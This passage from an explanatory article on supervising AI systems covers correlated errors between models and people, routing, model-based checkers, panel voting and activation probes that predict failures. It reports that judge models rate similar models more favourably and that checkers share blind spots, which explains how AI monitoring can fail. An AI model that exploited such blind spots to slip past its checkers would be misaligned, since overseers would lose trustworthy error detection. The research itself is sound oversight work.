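Pairing a model with people had more potential than pairing it with a second model. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. On the held-out test items, perfect selection between Sonnet and Gemini would have reached 74.9% accuracy, while perfect selection between people and either model would have reached 78% or 79%. People were slightly less accurate than both models, so a checker can be useful without being more accurate than the model it checks.

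Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes, so these figures don't apply to work in general. They required a test model to score below 70%, and they rejected one dataset about hidden flaws in code because the model got 95.8% of it right. Where an AI is right 98% of the time, the opportunity can't exceed two percentage points.

### What happened when the AI helped

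Other groups of people answered the same items with help from an AI. In one version, Sonnet suggested three answers with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| People's accuracy | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Divided tasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 61.7%, compared with 62.5% without help | 64.5%, compared with 62.5% |
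| Items the model got right | 7.3 points higher with help | 11.5 points higher |
| Items the model got wrong | 20.6%, compared with 36.7% | 21.8%, compared with 36.2% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have missed the problem. With suggestions from Sonnet, the opportunity shrank from 12.7% to about 7%, and perfect selection would have reached only about 72%.

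The researchers hoped that seeing several answers would help people notice a better alternative, so they put the three in random order and hid the model's confidence in each. But when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who chose one of the three picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. Gemini left people little to do, filling in 96% of the parts itself on questions about different cultures.

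The comparison is observational. The researchers ran each version as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed. The assistants couldn't search the web, but the models did when answering two of the datasets on their own. Still, the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues found a similar effect when the same radiologists read the same images with and without wrong AI results.

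### Choosing whose answer to use

One way to protect people's judgement is to let them answer alone and have a program, called a router, choose between their answer and the AI's. The router helps only if it picks the person more often when the person is right than when the AI is:

accuracy = AI accuracy + correct switches to the person − harmful switches to the person

A router that chose at random whenever the two models disagreed would score 65.3 + 6.35 − 7.75, or about 63.9%, which is worse than always using Sonnet.

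Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Routing sometimes helped slightly. Across all the test items, taking the more confident answer beat Sonnet alone by 0.9 points, though a gain of about 12 points was possible.

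Much of the trouble came from confident mistakes. The researchers asked each model every question five times and treated agreement among its answers as confidence. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the router kept that answer even though the people were right. With Gemini, one rule chose the AI's answer on 98% of all questions.

A developer can also train for complementarity directly. In learning to defer, a program learns from past cases when to hand a decision to a person. Shi and colleagues trained one on 794 questions for which they knew both the human answers and those of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The program sent about 96% of the roughly 3,100 test questions to people and got only 13 more right than people alone.

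A more ambitious version is to train the AI itself to be strongest where people are weak. Suppose a radiologist misses ten of 100 tumours. One program misses six, all among those ten, and a second misses 12, all of which the radiologist finds. The first program is more accurate. But if the radiologist and the program read every scan separately and the clinic follows up anything either one finds, six tumours are missed with the first program and none with the second. The clinic would also have to follow up false alarms from both the radiologist and the program.

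This works only if the radiologist's skill stays the same. Shi and colleagues criticise standard learning to defer for treating people's ability as fixed, when the help they receive changes it. If the radiologist relied on the program that misses 12 tumours, she might begin to miss some of those 12 too.

### Using another AI as the checker

People can't read everything that AI systems produce, so companies increasingly use one model to check another. That works best if the checker makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues, who compare the probabilities that models give to each answer, built a similarity measure for this called CAPA. It uses the same formula as error consistency but calculates observed and expected agreement differently. For questions with n options, where a1 and a2 are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer:

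observed agreement = average over questions of the sum, over all options, of (model 1's probability × model 2's probability)

expected agreement = a1·a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2) / (n − 1)

Suppose two models each give 80% to a wrong answer on a four-option question, 10% to the right answer and 5% to each of the others. If they favour the same wrong answer, their observed agreement on that question is about 66%. If they favour different wrong answers, it is about 9%. Error consistency would be the same in both cases.

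Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%).

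Differences between models also helped in training. When a large model was trained on labels from a small one, it improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. It learned to answer some questions that the small model got right but that a version of the large model trained on the true answers got wrong, so some of the gain must have come from the small model's knowledge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in separate data. When two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

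A serious objection to both studies is that their baselines for chance agreement ignore differences in question difficulty. Two unrelated models will fail together more often than these baselines predict if both find the same questions hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. Much of the excess similarity disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

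But they had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the analysis will attribute the shared failure to difficulty. Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't settle the question with data from the leaderboard with the 60% figure, which includes most of the well-known commercial models. On the other leaderboard, models clustered by developer, which they take as evidence of some real similarity.

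This dispute matters for predicting whether future models will reason similarly, but it matters less for choosing a model to check another's work today. An error that both models miss goes uncaught whether they share a weakness or the question was just hard.

The cost shows up when models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

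independent votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 / 4.1, or about 2.2, independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

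Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. That is probably too high, because the study drew ten votes at random from a pool of 100 on each item, which would hide any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The same pool also defined the right answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem with 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of questions had a correct answer from at least one model.

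Choosing a checker from another company is a common remedy, but it may help less than choosing a more accurate one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If p1 and p2 are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

both accept = p1·p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2))

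| Model's error rate | Checker's error rate | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

The table shows the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and between model families, using one method of reading judgements from the models' internal states. With that method, pairing models from different families reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, it increased them slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

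Choosing models that differ helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a program could compress their texts together. Under majority vote, groups of five chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) also found some benefit in changing the reviewer. Two reviews by different models shared 37% to 46% of their findings, compared with 52% to 62% for repeated reviews by the same model.

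### Predictable without being human-like

A cheap calculator gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 because it works from left to right. The correct answer is 14, and few competent people would get it wrong. But the calculator's error causes little trouble, because the rule behind it can be learned in one sentence and never changes. This is what Anthis and colleagues mean by clarity.

Language models have no rule that simple, so researchers have looked for ways to make the system indicate when it is likely to be wrong. The most direct is abstention, where the system declines to answer if it is unsure. Kohli's results show what a panel of nine model judges could achieve by abstaining when they disagree. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. On the rest, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

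Suppose the panel answered only when all nine models agreed and passed the other 681 items to a person. Those items would include about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, so the person could catch up to 90% of the errors. But the person would have to review two-thirds of the work, and the other 29 or so errors would get through because all nine models made them. If the models had been independent, almost no errors would have been shared by all nine.

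For some tasks, a panel of cheaper models may be enough to catch errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on multiple-choice knowledge questions, a checker from another model family was as good at exposing errors as a much stronger model, even though it was the same size as the model being checked. On open-ended factual questions, a stronger checker helped.

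A system can also answer every question and attach a confidence to each answer. It is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Calibration alone doesn't show a supervisor which answers to check. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of answers in Shi and colleagues' study, so it would have been perfectly calibrated if it had given 65.3% confidence to every answer, but identical scores can't help a supervisor find the errors.

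AUROC measures how well a warning separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's scored 0.68. Agreement among the three people was a slightly worse guide to their own errors, at 0.64. Adjusting the confidence figures to match actual success rates improved calibration but didn't necessarily raise these scores.

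### Reading a warning from inside the model

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested whether a model's errors can be predicted before it writes anything. As a model processes a question, it computes numbers called activations. The researchers trained a simple program, called a linear probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model would answer correctly. They used maths and coding questions for which they already knew the result.

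The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 in most tests, and it usually predicted failure better than the length or wording of the question did. But its predictions got worse when OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. The table shows its results on maths questions. The last two columns are an illustration. They assume that risk scores follow bell curves and that a supervisor reviews the riskiest fifth of 1,000 answers and catches every error among them.

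| Reasoning effort | Correct answers | AUROC | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 70 | 64 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 37 | 49 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 28 | 52 |

The supervisor would catch about a third of the model's errors at high effort, compared with half at low effort. She would still miss fewer errors in total at high effort, because the model makes fewer mistakes. A more complex probe recovered most of the lost accuracy at high effort, with an AUROC of 0.76.

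Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared the model's difficulties with people's, using about 4,000 maths competition problems that secondary school students had taken. The activations predicted how hard a problem was for the students better than they predicted how often the model would solve it. As GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, its predicted difficulty resembled the students' less. Still, at every setting, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did. A supervisor with such a probe would therefore do better to follow it than to judge by what people find hard.

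A prediction made before the model starts can't account for what happens during the attempt, so a model with high error-incoherence will remain hard to predict this way.

### Can a warning replace the supervisor's own knowledge?

A machine warning is easier to update than a supervisor's mental model. A supervisor may take months to learn a new version's weak spots, while a developer can retrain a probe on any set of questions with known answers. However, outside users can't see the activations of most leading commercial models, so they would depend on the developer for the warning.

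Warnings can also fail on unfamiliar work. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on the kinds of claim it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A supervisor would need to know which tasks the detector had been tested on, and this knowledge is part of a mental model.

A warning also marks a case as risky without identifying the error. Suppose a perfect detector had flagged every one of Sonnet's errors in Shi and colleagues' study, and people's own answers had replaced Sonnet's on those items. People were right on 36.7% of the flagged items, so accuracy would have risen to 78.0%, the same as with perfect selection. People might do better in practice, because they might look harder at an item they knew the AI had got wrong. On a yes-or-no question, knowing that the answer is wrong is enough to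 correct it.

We know less about how people would use an imperfect detector. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each question to a suitable model. This matched the best model's accuracy on one maths test at up to 70% lower cost, but they didn't show the warnings to anyone. In the earlier experiment with notes about an AI's weak spots, people relied on the AI more when there was no note. If supervisors responded to the probe's warnings in the same way, they would be less careful with the errors it missed, which were 52 out of 80 in the high-effort example.

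Some errors come with no sign of doubt. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts at each of those 39 unsafe robot tasks, so a warning based on disagreement between its attempts would not have been triggered. The people who refused the tasks hadn't seen Sonnet's answers or any record of its failures, so they presumably recognised that the tasks were dangerous.
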